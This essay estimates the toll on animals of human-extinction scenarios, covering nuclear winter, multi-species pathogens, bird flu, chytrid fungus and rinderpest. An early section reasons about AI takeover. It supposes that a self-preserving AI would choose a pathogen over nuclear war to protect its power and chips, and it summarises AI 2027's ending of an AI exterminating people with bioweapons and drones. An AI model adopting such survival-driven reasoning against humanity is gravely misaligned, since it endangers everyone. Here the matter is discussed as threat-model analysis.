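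In the table of invented wars, this would raise the chance of extinction after a severe war. If that chance were 2% instead of 0.1%, the average share of birds killed in wars that end in human extinction would fall from 77% to 52%. The argument from hardiness is therefore strongest when one event kills everyone quickly. How much weaker it is in other cases depends on how often small human populations die out. Small groups of people have lived for thousands of years on islands and in deserts, which is some evidence that this does not happen often.

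The second stage can also be deliberate. RAND's report gives the example of a pathogen followed by nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres, so the pathogen doesn't need to be over 99% lethal. The strikes would harm more animals than the disease alone, though probably far fewer than a war that burned every large city. Hunting down the survivors one group at a time instead would harm even fewer.

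### What an AI would have reason to avoid

An AI runs on electricity and chips, and someone has to maintain both. RAND's report says that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that planned to outlive humanity would have to wait until robots could maintain that infrastructure.

An AI that wants to survive would also have a reason to avoid nuclear war, which would destroy power grids and factories and darken the sky over its solar panels. A disease would do none of this damage, so such an AI would be more likely to choose a targeted route. This reasoning doesn't apply if the AI is reckless or doesn't care about surviving, or if people start the war themselves.

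The same reasoning gives little protection to ecosystems, because machines don't need pollinators, topsoil or fish. Extreme heat would make computers harder to cool, which gives an AI some reason not to overheat the planet, but it could clear a forest for solar panels without losing anything it needs.

### How takeover scenarios depict the killing

AI 2027, a forecast published in 2025 as a story with two endings, follows this pattern closely. In the ending where the United States refuses to slow down, the AI spends about two years building a robot economy with human help. By early 2030 factories fill large parts of the ocean, and over the next few months more factories and solar panels spread across prairies and ice caps. The AI then kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. By 2035 it has reshaped the Earth's surface, and animals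 and plants remain only as stored genomes and brain scans.

Nearly all animals die in this ending, though it mentions them in only about one sentence. Some would have lost their habitat before the attack on humans. The construction causes the damage, so the final toll would be the same even if the weapons harmed no other species. Anyone who judged the harm to animals only by how the humans are killed would rank this story among the mildest cases.

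*AI 2027* stresses that its scenario is a guess. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that death by pathogen is far from certain once both sides have powerful AI. If he is right, the scenario is less likely, but not necessarily better for animals, because an AI whose first attempt failed might turn to cruder methods.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers several reasons why an AI takeover might kill people. One is industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. The same thing would kill both people and animals, so the argument from hardiness applies in full. People in sealed shelters could survive for some time after the oceans became too hot for fish.

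In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that industry would kill people passively like this, because people would fight back unless the AI had disempowered them almost instantly. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and gives only an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people.

That objection doesn't apply to animals, because they can't organise a resistance. If Levin is right, an AI that aimed to expand would have to defeat people first, perhaps by a method that spared other species. Afterwards, the animals would still be living where the AI wanted to build its factories.

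## Estimating the toll of a nuclear winter

Climate scientists have simulated nuclear winter in detail but have concentrated on sunlight, temperature and plankton. Almost nobody has modelled the effects on land animals. An estimate of the toll therefore starts from fairly good physics and becomes less reliable with each later step.

### From burning cities to soot

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings, which can then catch fire. Where there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries smoke high into the atmosphere. The National Academies list several poorly understood aspects of these fires, including how rubble burns compared with standing buildings and how often the blast would put fires out.

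Soot that gets high enough keeps rising, because sunlight heats it and the air around it. Smoke from a 2017 forest fire in British Columbia climbed from about 12 km to over 20 km within a few weeks this way. Rain doesn't form at such heights, so nothing washes the soot out. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated the release of 150 Tg of soot over the two countries during one week in May. The simulated soot covered much of the Northern Hemisphere after a week and drifted into the Southern Hemisphere after two.

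The figure of 150 Tg of soot comes from an earlier estimate that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, aimed at urban areas, would produce 180 Tg. Researchers rounded the 180 Tg down to allow for soot that rain removes early on. Coupe and colleagues describe the scenario as near the worst case. The National Academies consider 2,000 warheads plausible for a large war, and expect military planners to aim mostly outside cities, where there is less to burn. For a regional war, such as one between India and Pakistan, many simulations use 5 Tg, but some use up to 47 Tg.

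Coupe and colleagues compared a run of a recent climate model with a 2007 run of an older one. In the newer model, soot particles clump together and grow, so they fall out of the atmosphere faster. Soot drops to about 37% of its starting amount in 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 years in the older model. After ten years, less than 2 Tg remains in the newer model, compared with 19 Tg in the older one.

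### Darkness and cold

In both models, the Earth's surface gets 30% to 40% of its normal sunlight for the first six months. In the newer model, the light stays below 40% for three years and takes about ten years to return to normal. Parts of the polar regions receive less than 5% of their usual light in the first summer.

One year after the war, the average surface temperature is 9.5 °C lower in the newer model, and the older model's result is within 0.2 °C of that. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991, one of the largest in a century, cooled the Earth by 0.5 °C. The oceans lose heat slowly, so the coldest point comes two to three years after the war, according to Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview of the research.

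Land cools much more than the global average. North America and Eurasia are at least 20 °C colder than usual for up to three summers, and in the second summer the freezing line reaches northern Texas. In Iowa the daily low rises above freezing only once in two years. Worldwide rainfall drops by about half at its lowest, and the Asian summer monsoon fails for at least seven years, although some deserts, including parts of the Sahara, get more rain than now.

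A war that produced 5 Tg of soot would be far milder. In the simulations behind *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* (2022), it cuts sunlight by about 11 watts per square metre, or roughly 7%, and cools the sea surface by half a degree. The National Academies put the lower end of global cooling from nuclear wars at about 1 °C. Most wild species survived past volcanic eruptions that cooled the Earth by that much, though soot stays in the atmosphere longer than volcanic haze.

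### Plants and plankton

The effect on land plants is hard to predict. Ecologists have mostly studied slow warming, and the National Academies warn against reversing those results to predict the effects of a sudden cooling. Cold shortens the growing season in northern forests. In dry grassland, however, cooler air draws less water out of the soil, which might help plants even if less rain falls. Measurements at 296 sites on the American Great Plains suggest that a cooler climate could increase growth there.

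That is believable for a small war. After a 150 Tg war, much of the Great Plains would freeze in midsummer, and plants cannot use extra soil moisture when the ground is frozen. The National Academies themselves expect regions to differ less as the war gets larger.

A simulated asteroid impact gives a rough idea of how much a nuclear winter would reduce plant growth. In *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, an asteroid about 500 to 700 metres across throws up as much as 400 Tg of dust, which cools the Earth by up to 4 °C. Plant growth falls by up to 36% on land and 25% in the sea, and the dust settles within about two years. A nuclear war that put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere would cool the Earth more than twice as much and for longer, so plant growth on land would probably fall by more than 36%.

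*A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* directly simulates the effects on the ocean of a US–Russia war and several wars between India and Pakistan. After the US–Russia war, global plankton growth falls by nearly half within months and stays 20% to 40% below normal for over four years. Dim light is the main cause, but the ocean also mixes more deeply as its surface cools, which carries plankton down into the dark. In the far North Atlantic, growth drops by more than 95% in the year after the war. In the Sargasso Sea, off the American east coast, it falls by only 30% and then rises above normal, because the same mixing brings up nutrients that were scarce there.

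In the tropical Pacific, trade winds normally push surface water west, and cold, nutrient-rich water wells up along the equator to replace it. In simulations of nuclear war, these winds reverse and the upwelling stops, the science magazine Eos reported in 2020. The result resembles an El Niño, the natural warming of the tropical Pacific every few years, but it lasts seven or eight years after a US–Russia war and one to five after wars between India and Pakistan. In the published study, phytoplankton (the microscopic algae that feed most sea life) fall by 40% in the equatorial Pacific, according to Rutgers' *Unprecedented warming in equatorial Pacific Ocean could last up to seven years*.

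### Starvation and cold

Almost none of this work estimates how the food shortage would affect animals, and for those on land we can only reason from diet and body size. A small bird carries enough fat for a few cold nights, while a deer might last for weeks or months. Neither could survive three years without a proper summer unless it reached somewhere warmer, where it would compete with the animals already there. Many tropical animals have no defence against frost and would die of cold before they starved. Wolves and vultures would eat well on carcasses for a season and then run out of food too.

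Hungry people would add to the toll. The National Academies expect that farmers who lose their northern harvests might clear more forest in the tropics, where the most species live. Starving people would presumably also hunt any animal they could eat. This harm would be worse in a nuclear winter than in a quick extinction, because billions of people would spend months or years looking for food.

Most farmed animals would die early. Chickens and pigs eat grain that people would need, so farmers would have to slaughter them or let them starve. Cattle on southern pastures might last longer.

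If wild populations shrink in line with their food, a 150 Tg war would kill well over a third of wild birds and mammals worldwide and nearly all of them in the far north. A figure of 70% for birds is a guess, but not an extravagant one. The animal-years formula also needs a small change, because it assumed that recovery begins at once. In a nuclear winter, populations would stay low for some years first. If they stay down for D years and then recover with time constant T, then:

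Loss ≈ N × f × (D + T) animal-years

For 50 billion birds, if f is 0.7, D is seven years and T is ten years, the loss is about 600 billion bird-years. About 245 billion of those are lost in the seven years before recovery begins.

*A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* cites a fisheries simulation with a less grim result for fish than the plankton figures suggest. The weight of fish in the sea falls by about 20% over the first ten years after a US–Russia war. By year 15, it is about 15% higher than it would have been without the war, because nutrients brought up by deep mixing feed more plankton. If fish numbers follow weight and stay 20% lower for the full ten years, the sea loses two fish-years for every fish now alive. A 15% gain would make up that loss in about 13 years.

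The model assumes that sea life adjusts to the new temperatures immediately, and it leaves out individual species and the difficulty of hunting by sight in dim water. Coastal seas also cool far more than the open ocean, by over 25 °C in the South China Sea. The 20% estimate is therefore probably too low. But the later gain has a sound physical cause, so a nuclear winter might eventually leave the sea with more fish, which matters if future animals are counted.

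The effect on corals and shellfish is also mixed. Cold water is less acidic at first, which helps animals that build shells. But it also absorbs more carbon dioxide, so a year or two later it holds less of the dissolved mineral they need, and the shortage lasts at least 15 years.

### Ozone loss and fallout

Soot heats the stratosphere by more than 100 °C for about three years, and the heat destroys ozone, the gas that shields the surface from harmful ultraviolet light. After a large war the soot also blocks this light, so exposure rises only once the soot has cleared, while ozone is still depleted. The National Academies cite a simulation of a war that produces 150 Tg of soot, in which ultraviolet light rises 10% to 20% above normal about eight years after the war and stays there for about four years. Surviving animals in soil or deep water would be protected, but plankton near the surface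 and frogspawn in shallow ponds would be exposed.

In one model, ultraviolet light increases by 5% to 10% for a few years after a nuclear war that puts 5 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. In another, it increases by 30% to 80% in summer at middle latitudes. These are the only two studies of ultraviolet light after a nuclear war, so there is no good reason to prefer either.

The National Academies excluded fallout from their assessment because Congress had asked only about other effects on the atmosphere. Heavy radioactive particles land within a day, mostly downwind of explosions at ground level, and finer ones spread around the world. In the worst areas, radiation in the first days would kill mammals and birds, and grazing animals would swallow particles with their food. Insects can survive far higher doses, and a few centimetres of soil protect animals in burrows quite well. The radiation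 fades quickly, to about a thousandth of its first-hour strength after two weeks, and the wildlife around Chernobyl suggests that animal populations can persist despite the remaining radiation.

Leaving out fallout makes the estimated toll too low, but probably not by much for a large war. All of the National Academies' scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere, where the cold is also worst, so many of the animals that fallout kills would otherwise freeze or starve within the year. The omission matters more for a small war, because most of the animals that fallout kills would otherwise survive.

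### How long recovery takes

| | Regional war (5 Tg) | US–Russia war (150 Tg) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight at the surface | Down about 7% | Down 60% to 70% |
| Average surface temperature | Down about 1 °C | Down 9 °C or more |
| Average sea surface temperature | Down 0.5 °C | Down about 6 °C |
| Growth of ocean plankton | Down perhaps 5%, if it scales with light | Down nearly 50%, then 20% to 40% for over four years |
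| Extra ultraviolet light | 5% to 10%, or 30% to 80% in summer | 10% to 20%, from about year eight |

After a war that produces 150 Tg of soot, sunlight returns within about ten years, but the Earth is still 0.5 to 1 °C colder than before up to 15 years after the war. The top 100 metres of the sea take 15 to 20 years to warm up again, and water at 200 to 400 metres takes about 80. Arctic sea ice spreads by some 10 million square kilometres at its peak and may never fully retreat, since ice reflects sunlight that would otherwise warm it. Among surviving species, fast-breeding animals could be back to their old numbers within a few decades, but slow breeders such as elephants and albatrosses would take much longer.

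### Kaiho's estimates of species loss

*Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* (Kaiho, 2022) is a rare attempt to estimate how many species a nuclear war would drive extinct. Kaiho plotted the share of species lost in past extinctions against four causes: temperature change, pollution (using mercury in old sediments as a proxy), deforestation and soot in the stratosphere. He then projected each cause up to the year 2500 with no nuclear war, a minor one (such as between India and Pakistan) or a major one (such as between the United States and Russia), and used the curves to estimate the expected species loss.

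The soot curve gives a loss of 10% to 20% of animal species for a minor war, 40% to 50% for a major war and 70% for the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. When Kaiho combines all four causes, the figures are lower:

| | Likely case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war | 12–14% | 23–33% |
| Major nuclear war | 28–31% | 43–51% |

The two cases differ in how soon people curb emissions, pollution and deforestation. In the likely case, a minor war gives 17% to 19%.

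Kaiho's estimate of species loss from a major war falls from 40% to 50% for the war alone to about 30% when warming, pollution and deforestation are included, because Kaiho averages the four causes instead of adding them up. Suppose soot alone implies a loss of 48% and each of the other three causes implies 20%. With equal weights, the average is (48 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4, or 27%. Without a war, the soot figure is zero and the average is 15%, so the war adds 12 percentage points, a quarter of its soot-only figure. Kaiho also tries giving pollution and deforestation less weight, especially at sea, but the effect is similar.

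The four curves shouldn't be averaged, because they don't estimate the same thing. Kaiho says that soot is independent of the other causes, and a war that wipes out 45% of species can't wipe out fewer because people have also cut down forests. If the causes act independently, the surviving shares should be multiplied. A war that removes 45% of species and other causes that remove 13% would leave 0.55 × 0.87, or 48%, which is a loss of 52%.

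The combined figure also assumes that people go on burning fuel and farming for centuries. If the war or its aftermath killed everyone, those pressures would mostly stop, so the soot-only figure is more relevant to human extinction, provided that the soot curve is right.

Kaiho's curve relating species loss to cooling may well have the wrong shape, because the asteroid is the only past event on it. Kaiho used the curve to predict the losses from the two wars, so those figures can't be used to check it. Suppose a war cools the Earth half as much as the asteroid did. If species loss is proportional to cooling, the war destroys 35% of species. If loss rises with the square of cooling, the war destroys about 18%, and if it rises with the square root, about 49%. All three curves pass through zero and the data point for the asteroid, so the fossil evidence fits them equally well.

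Coupe and colleagues cite simulations with tens of thousands of teragrams (Tg) of soot after the asteroid, more than a hundred times as much as in a 150 Tg war, though Kaiho calculated the asteroid's soot by another method. A hundredth of the soot can do much more than a hundredth of the damage, because extra soot makes little difference once the sky is nearly black. Still, the asteroid made the surface too dark for photosynthesis, while a 150 Tg war would leave about a third of the light.

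The ice ages are another reason to suspect that 40% to 50% is too high. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) cites research in which a US–Russia war cools the Earth at least as much as the last ice age did at its coldest, 18,000 years ago. The species alive today descend from animals that survived that cold. But those ancestors had thousands of years to move south, and soot wasn't blocking the sunlight, so their survival is only mildly reassuring.

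Because the curve is calibrated at only one point, it supports the claims that more soot destroys more species and that a war producing 150 Tg of soot would destroy fewer than the asteroid did, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the loss would be 15% or 50%.

In 2023 Kaiho published a revision with higher figures for land. In the revision, a nuclear conflict brings the loss to about 40% to 70% of land vertebrate species and 25% to 50% of marine animal species, including the margin of error. The comparable 2022 figures for land vertebrates after a major war were 29% to 36% in the likely case. Such a large change in one year shows that the estimate is not yet stable, and the wide new ranges probably reflect the uncertainty better than the narrow old ones.

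### Which animals the asteroid spared

The asteroid impact 66 million years ago is a better guide to which kinds of animal survive a long darkness than to how many species die. On land, size mattered most. All dinosaurs except some birds died out, and hardly any land animal heavier than a large dog survived. The surviving mammals, lizards and frogs were mostly small. Small animals could shelter from heat and cold in a hole or under a log. Fossil animals are rarely found in their burrows, so the advantage of burrowing is partly an inference.

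Diet also affected survival. Animals that ate living leaves, or hunted those that did, lost their food when plants stopped growing. Dead wood, leaf litter and carcasses were plentiful, and so were the insects and worms that fed on them. This probably explains why turtles, crocodiles, many fish and other animals in rivers and lakes did comparatively well. Much of the food in a river is dead plant matter that washes in from the land, and cold-blooded animals can go for months without a meal.

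In the sea, losses were heaviest near the surface. Many kinds of plankton died out, along with the ammonites (shelled relatives of squid) and the large marine reptiles. Animals on the deep sea floor fared better.

By this pattern, a severe nuclear winter would be hardest on elephants, deer, big cats, apes, whales, seabirds, and insects that need flowers or fresh leaves. Rats, shrews, beetles, woodlice, springtails and deep-sea worms would be the most likely to survive. Even the animal groups that survived in the past lost many species and, presumably, most of their members.

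Fresh water might be a poorer refuge in a nuclear winter than it was after the asteroid struck. The Earth was warmer then, and shallow northern lakes today could freeze to the bottom during a winter that lasts for years. The National Academies also expect ash, polluted runoff and changes in river flow to harm freshwater animals, but they found no models of what nuclear explosions would do to rivers and lakes.

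### The dispute over soot

Every figure for a 150 Tg war depends on 150 Tg of soot reaching the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about whether that much would. Researchers at Rutgers University and their colleagues at other universities and civilian laboratories, including Coupe and Alan Robock, disagree with scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the Los Alamos team, led by Jon Reisner, predicts that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, so the effects would be milder.

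The disagreement is about how much of a city burns, how much soot that makes and how high the smoke climbs. The close match between the two climate models can't settle this, because Coupe and colleagues started their simulation with the soot already in the upper atmosphere, at roughly the height where airliners fly. Robock also worked on both simulations, so they are less independent than simulations from rival groups would be.

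Ross attributes the dispute largely to who employs the scientists. Weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps the option of a first strike, and nuclear winter makes such a strike look suicidal even if the enemy never fires back. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Edward Teller had the same argument in the 1980s. Teller didn't deny that the climate might cool, but insisted that the uncertainties were too great to know whether it would. Ross complains that the weapons scientists don't collaborate with their civilian colleagues, despite having far more resources.

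These motives may be real, but they aren't evidence about how high smoke rises above a burning city. The civilian scientists also have aims, as Ross admits, and the paper by Coupe and colleagues ends with a call for nuclear disarmament. Better fire models and measurements would do more to resolve the matter than investigating who funds the researchers.

The National Academies mostly avoided taking sides in their 2025 report and ran no simulations of their own. According to Ross, they found broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole Earth, but conflicting results on whether that much soot would get there. They consider fires, ecosystems and the way the weapons would be used to be poorly understood. Uncertainty from each step carries over into the next, so it is greatest for the effects on animals, which come last.

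Some of their findings suggest that the standard scenarios are too severe. They think a country would use about half of its arsenal, not all of it. Other gaps could make the estimates too high or too low. Many simulations treat smoke as pure black carbon, but real smoke also contains organic compounds, which can shorten its time in the stratosphere and might increase ozone loss lower down. Results for the ocean come from a single model. The National Academies want several teams to run the same scenarios and compare their results, and a United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

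The dispute affects the likelihood of human extinction by nuclear winter more than it affects the toll on animals if that happened. If Los Alamos is right, most nuclear wars would cause little cooling and would not kill everyone. Extinction by nuclear winter would then be less likely, but it would still require an enormous amount of soot. Unless something else killed the last survivors later, the winter would have to be darker and colder than the one Coupe and colleagues simulated. Its effect on animals would lie somewhere between that of the simulated winter and that of the asteroid.

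### Common errors in using these figures

The share of species lost is easily mistaken for the share of animals killed, but the two can differ widely. Losing only rare species, such as the rarest birds, would kill few animals. The share of animals killed can also be much higher than the share of species lost. Suppose there are 100 species with a million members each. If 45 species die out and each of the others loses 90% of its members, 45% of species are lost but 94.5% of the animals have died. Kaiho's figures are consistent with either case.

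Kaiho's 28% to 31% also includes the 12% to 14% that would be lost without a war, so by Kaiho's method the war accounts for about 16 percentage points.

A 40% drop in phytoplankton does not necessarily mean 40% fewer fish, though people sometimes assume it does. The 40% figure also applies only to the equatorial Pacific. Fish can move, and some eat prey that built up before the war, but a fish that hatches in a year with no spring bloom may starve even if the year's total plankton is only slightly below normal.

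Many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today. Their results might still be useful for imagining a war that kills everyone, but they don't describe a likely war with today's arsenals.

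## Estimating the toll of a pathogen that infects many species

A pathogen harms only the species it can infect and those that depend on them, whereas a nuclear winter darkens the sky over all animals at once. Measles, for example, infects people but not trout. The toll could therefore range from the world's remaining apes to a large part of the animal kingdom. Past epidemics in animals suggest a toll towards the lower end, and mirror bacteria are the main reason to think a disease could do far more harm.

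### Which animals a pathogen can reach

A virus multiplies only inside cells, and to enter a cell it has to bind to particular molecules on the cell's surface. Closely related animals tend to have similar surface molecules and immune defences. A virus that is deadly to humans is therefore more likely to be deadly to chimpanzees than to chickens, and would very rarely infect fish or insects.

Spillover occurs when a pathogen passes from one species to another, usually from animals to people. In spillback, people pass it back to animals. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, probably came from bats, perhaps through another animal, and people then passed it to farmed mink and wild deer, neither of which is closely related to humans.

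The harm to those animals was small. On the first Dutch mink farms to report the virus, only a few per cent of the mink died. Denmark nevertheless killed more than 15 million mink in late 2020 to protect people, far more than the disease killed. *SARS-CoV-2 exposure in wild white-tailed deer* (Chandler, Bevins and colleagues, 2021) reported antibodies in 40% of 385 blood samples from deer in four American states, but no sign that deer were dying. A virus can therefore spread through a new species and do it little harm.

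Crowding also affects the toll, because a sick animal can infect only those it meets or whose surroundings it contaminates. *Endangered Galápagos sea lions and fur seals* warns that bird flu could be catastrophic for those animals because they gather in large numbers on shore and have no immunity from earlier outbreaks. Farmed animals are the most crowded. Most of the 31 billion farmed land animals are chickens, so a disease that killed both people and chickens would affect a very large number of animals even if it infected no other species.

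### Three quantities that determine the toll

The toll depends on the share of species that are susceptible, the death rate in each of them, and whether the pathogen persists. An invented example shows how these combine. Suppose a pathogen can infect 20% of bird species, which have average populations, and kills half the birds in each. The fraction of all birds that die is then:

f = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

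That is 5 billion of the world's 50 billion birds. If the pathogen disappears after a year and the time constant for recovery is ten years, the formula for a delayed recovery gives 50 billion × 0.1 × (1 + 10), or 55 billion bird-years. If the pathogen instead persists and keeps those species at half their old numbers for 200 years, the loss is 50 billion × 0.1 × (200 + 10), or about 1 trillion bird-years, which is 19 times as much.

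It is also more than the 600 billion bird-years estimated for a nuclear winter that kills 70% of birds. Persistence can therefore matter more than deadliness, though people tend to notice it less because a population that stays small doesn't leave beaches covered in carcasses.

### Bird flu since 2021

The H5N1 strain of bird flu is the best current example of a virus with a broad host range. According to *Skuas as sentinels of high pathogenicity avian influenza H5N1*, it has been detected in more than 400 species of wild bird and 60 of wild mammal, and since 2021 it has spread to every continent except Australia. Those 400 species are about 4% of all bird species. The true share is probably higher because nobody tests most wild birds. But a single infected bird is enough to put its species on the list, so the count is a poor guide to how many species are in danger.

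Some species have suffered badly. The same paper cites estimates that the virus killed 40% of the Peruvian pelicans in Peru in 2022 and 10% of South American sea lions in 2022 and 2023. It also repeats a claim that 60% of northern gannets in the North Atlantic died in 2022. That figure looks too high. On Bass Rock in Scotland, the largest gannet colony in the world, a 2023 count found about 30% fewer occupied nest sites than the previous count in 2014.

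Bird flu has killed far more seals and sea lions than earlier outbreaks suggested it would. It killed fewer than 200 seals in Europe and North America between 2016 and mid-2022, according to *Epidemiological data of an influenza A/H5N1 outbreak in elephant seals in Argentina*. It then killed at least 30,000 sea lions in five South American countries and more than 17,000 elephant seal pups at Península Valdés in Argentina. Virus samples indicate that it was spreading between marine mammals rather than arriving from birds each time, and that it could still infect birds.

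The virus then spread to the islands around Antarctica. At South Georgia, home to the world's largest population of southern elephant seals, researchers counted breeding females on the three largest breeding beaches before and after it arrived. *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Viruses (HPAIV) Associated with Major Southern Elephant Seal Decline at South Georgia* reports 47% fewer in 2024 than in 2022, though some of the missing females may have skipped a breeding season rather than died. In the Crozet islands, *Circumpolar spread of avian influenza H5N1 to southern Indian Ocean islands* describes a beach where the number of live pups fell from more than 270 to 8 within a few weeks. King penguins, skuas and albatrosses died there too.

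Losing adult females is worse for a seal population than losing the same number of pups. Many pups would have died young anyway, while a female that dies at six might have had a pup nearly every year for another decade. This is why the South Georgia count is more worrying than the much larger number of dead pups in Argentina.

The deaths also look unpleasant, which matters to anyone who counts suffering. *Pinnipeds and avian influenza* describes elephant seals that coughed and struggled to breathe, and skuas that twitched, had neck spasms and could not fly.

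The epizootic had not ended by 2026. That January, Falchieri, Bentley and colleagues reported both H5N1 and a related strain, H5N5, in a single die-off of British seabirds, with dead seals at the same site (*Detection of Two High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza Virus (HPAIV) Subtypes*, 2026).

H5N1 shows that one virus can cause mass deaths among birds and mammals on several continents and nearly uninhabited islands within about three years. However, it has not driven any known species extinct so far, and it is a poor model of a disease that kills every human because it has killed only hundreds of people since 2003.

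### Apes, frogs and bats

Ebola comes closer to a disease that kills humans and their relatives together. In *Ebola outbreak killed 5000 gorillas*, Bermejo, Rodríguez-Teijeiro and colleagues (2006) followed individually recognisable gorillas in a sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo. Over four months, 130 of 143 disappeared. A year later, 91 of 95 gorillas in neighbouring groups also disappeared. Deaths spread from group to group at intervals close to the length of the disease cycle, which suggests that gorillas were infecting each other. The total of 5,000 is an extrapolation to a larger area from these groups and nest counts.

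A death rate above 90% did not wipe out the species, because the virus never reached most gorillas. A later survey put the number of western lowland gorillas at about 360,000. But gorillas breed so slowly that they will take many decades to repopulate the areas they lost. If a disease like this killed every human, it would probably harm the other great apes more than almost any other animals.

The chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians, is the pathogen that has come closest to wiping out a large number of species. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) combined published records, conservation assessments and expert opinion in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*. They attributed declines in at least 501 species to the fungus. Of these, 90 have probably died out and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their members.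 Only 12% of the survivors showed signs of recovery.

Other researchers who tried to reproduce this result objected that the evidence for many of the 501 species was weak. Scientists identified the fungus only in the late 1990s, after many of the frogs had vanished, so Scheele and colleagues often had to infer the cause from the timing and pattern of a decline. The fungus clearly did great damage in Australia and Central America, where researchers watched frogs die as it arrived, but the number of species it caused to decline could be well below 501.

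The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome grows on hibernating bats and wakes them too often, so they burn their fat and starve before spring. In *The scope and severity of white-nose syndrome on hibernating bats in North America*, Cheng, Reichard and colleagues (2021) used winter counts from more than 200 sites across 27 American states and two Canadian provinces. They found that three species had declined by over 90% at affected sites in less than ten years. Bats in Europe and Asia carry the same fungus with little harm, probably because they have lived with it for a very long time.

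### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, a virus of cattle and their relatives, entered the Horn of Africa in the late 1880s and reached the southern end of the continent within about ten years. It killed most of the cattle in its path, perhaps 80% to 90%, along with huge numbers of buffalo, wildebeest, giraffes and antelopes. Nobody counted the wild animals, so figures for them come from travellers and colonial officials.

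Better evidence came when the disease disappeared. Vets vaccinated cattle around the Serengeti, in Tanzania, from the 1950s, and by the early 1960s the wildebeest were free of rinderpest too. Their number then rose from about 250,000 to 1.3 million in some 15 years. Rain also helped in the 1970s, but the timing of the increase fits the end of the disease well, which implies that rinderpest had kept the herd at perhaps a fifth of its potential size for around 70 years.

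The recovery also showed that the virus had depended on cattle, since nobody vaccinated the wildebeest. The outcome after human extinction is therefore hard to predict, because vaccination would end, but a disease that needs large herds of livestock might disappear along with the herds.

### Why disease rarely wipes out a species

ÓhÉigeartaigh's figure that disease contributed to only 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008 fits the rest of this record. Even very deadly diseases mostly leave survivors. One reason is that an epidemic runs out of victims. In the simplest mathematical model, the animals mix freely and the number each one meets falls with the population. Let R be the number of animals that the first case infects, and let x be the share of the population that never catches the disease. Then:

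x = e^(−R × (1 − x))

If R is 2, x is about 20%, so a fifth of the population survives even if the disease kills every animal that catches it. If R is 4, about 2% survive. For the median bird species, with 450,000 members, that leaves 9,000 birds. For a species with 1,000 members, it leaves 20, which one bad winter could kill. Real populations are also unevenly spread, and some animals resist infection, so more would usually survive than in the model.

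Diseases do cause extinctions when something breaks this pattern. In a 2005 review, *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*, de Castro and Bolker found that the cases with good evidence mostly involved small populations or a reservoir, meaning another species in which the pathogen survives. A pathogen with a reservoir can keep infecting the last few members of a rare species because it doesn't depend on them to survive. The chytrid fungus survives in frogs that tolerate it and can also last for some time in water, and many of the species it harmed lived on only one or two mountains.

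A pathogen's ability to survive outside animals has a similar effect. The white-nose fungus survives in caves without bats, so healthy bats that move into an empty cave can catch it. Bats in North America have survived partly because they were so numerous and widespread before the fungus arrived.

The native rats of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, had none of that protection. Ships brought black rats in 1899, and both native species were gone within about ten years. In 2008, Wyatt and colleagues tested museum specimens and found a blood parasite in native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but in none collected earlier. The black rats were presumably the reservoir. The sample was small, but the finding makes disease a good explanation for how two abundant species disappeared so quickly.

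The 3.7% is probably too low, because researchers rarely examine the last members of a species and disease leaves less evidence than hunting or logging does. Scheele and colleagues attribute the loss of 90 amphibian species to the chytrid fungus. If all 90 belong among the roughly 700 vertebrate species that Dirzo and colleagues count as lost since 1500, they alone make up about 13% of that total. Even so, other causes account for most extinctions.

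The record also covers only diseases that did not kill every human. A pathogen that killed everyone would have to reach isolated communities and keep infecting people as their numbers fell. An animal reservoir or persistence in soil or water would help with both. Unless the disease is confined to humans, the features that would let it kill everyone are therefore much the same as those that would make it dangerous to rare animals. Applying the 3.7% to this route would underestimate the harm.

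As a rough guess, an ordinary pathogen of this kind would kill most great apes, many monkeys and perhaps some livestock, but would not harm fish or arthropods. The toll among mammals would depend heavily on bats and rodents, which make up at least 60% of wild mammals by number. Both groups carry many viruses that are deadly to people without becoming very ill themselves. If they also tolerated this pathogen, most wild mammals would survive, even if the larger and better-known species suffered heavy losses.

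### What happens when diseased species disappear

A pathogen can deprive predators of food by killing their prey. Zipkin, DiRenzo and colleagues surveyed snakes at a site in Panama before and after the chytrid fungus killed most of the frogs there. In *Tropical snake diversity collapses after widespread amphibian loss* (2020), they estimated an 85% probability that the site had fewer snake species afterwards. Many of the remaining snakes were also thinner. The paper gives a probability rather than a before-and-after count because snakes are hard to find.

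A disease that removed large grazing animals would change the vegetation in ways that suit some animals and harm others. When the Serengeti's wildebeest recovered from rinderpest, they ate so much grass that fires had less to burn, and more young trees survived. Holdo and colleagues (2009) traced these effects through decades of data. Losing the grazers would reverse them, producing taller grass, more fire and fewer trees.

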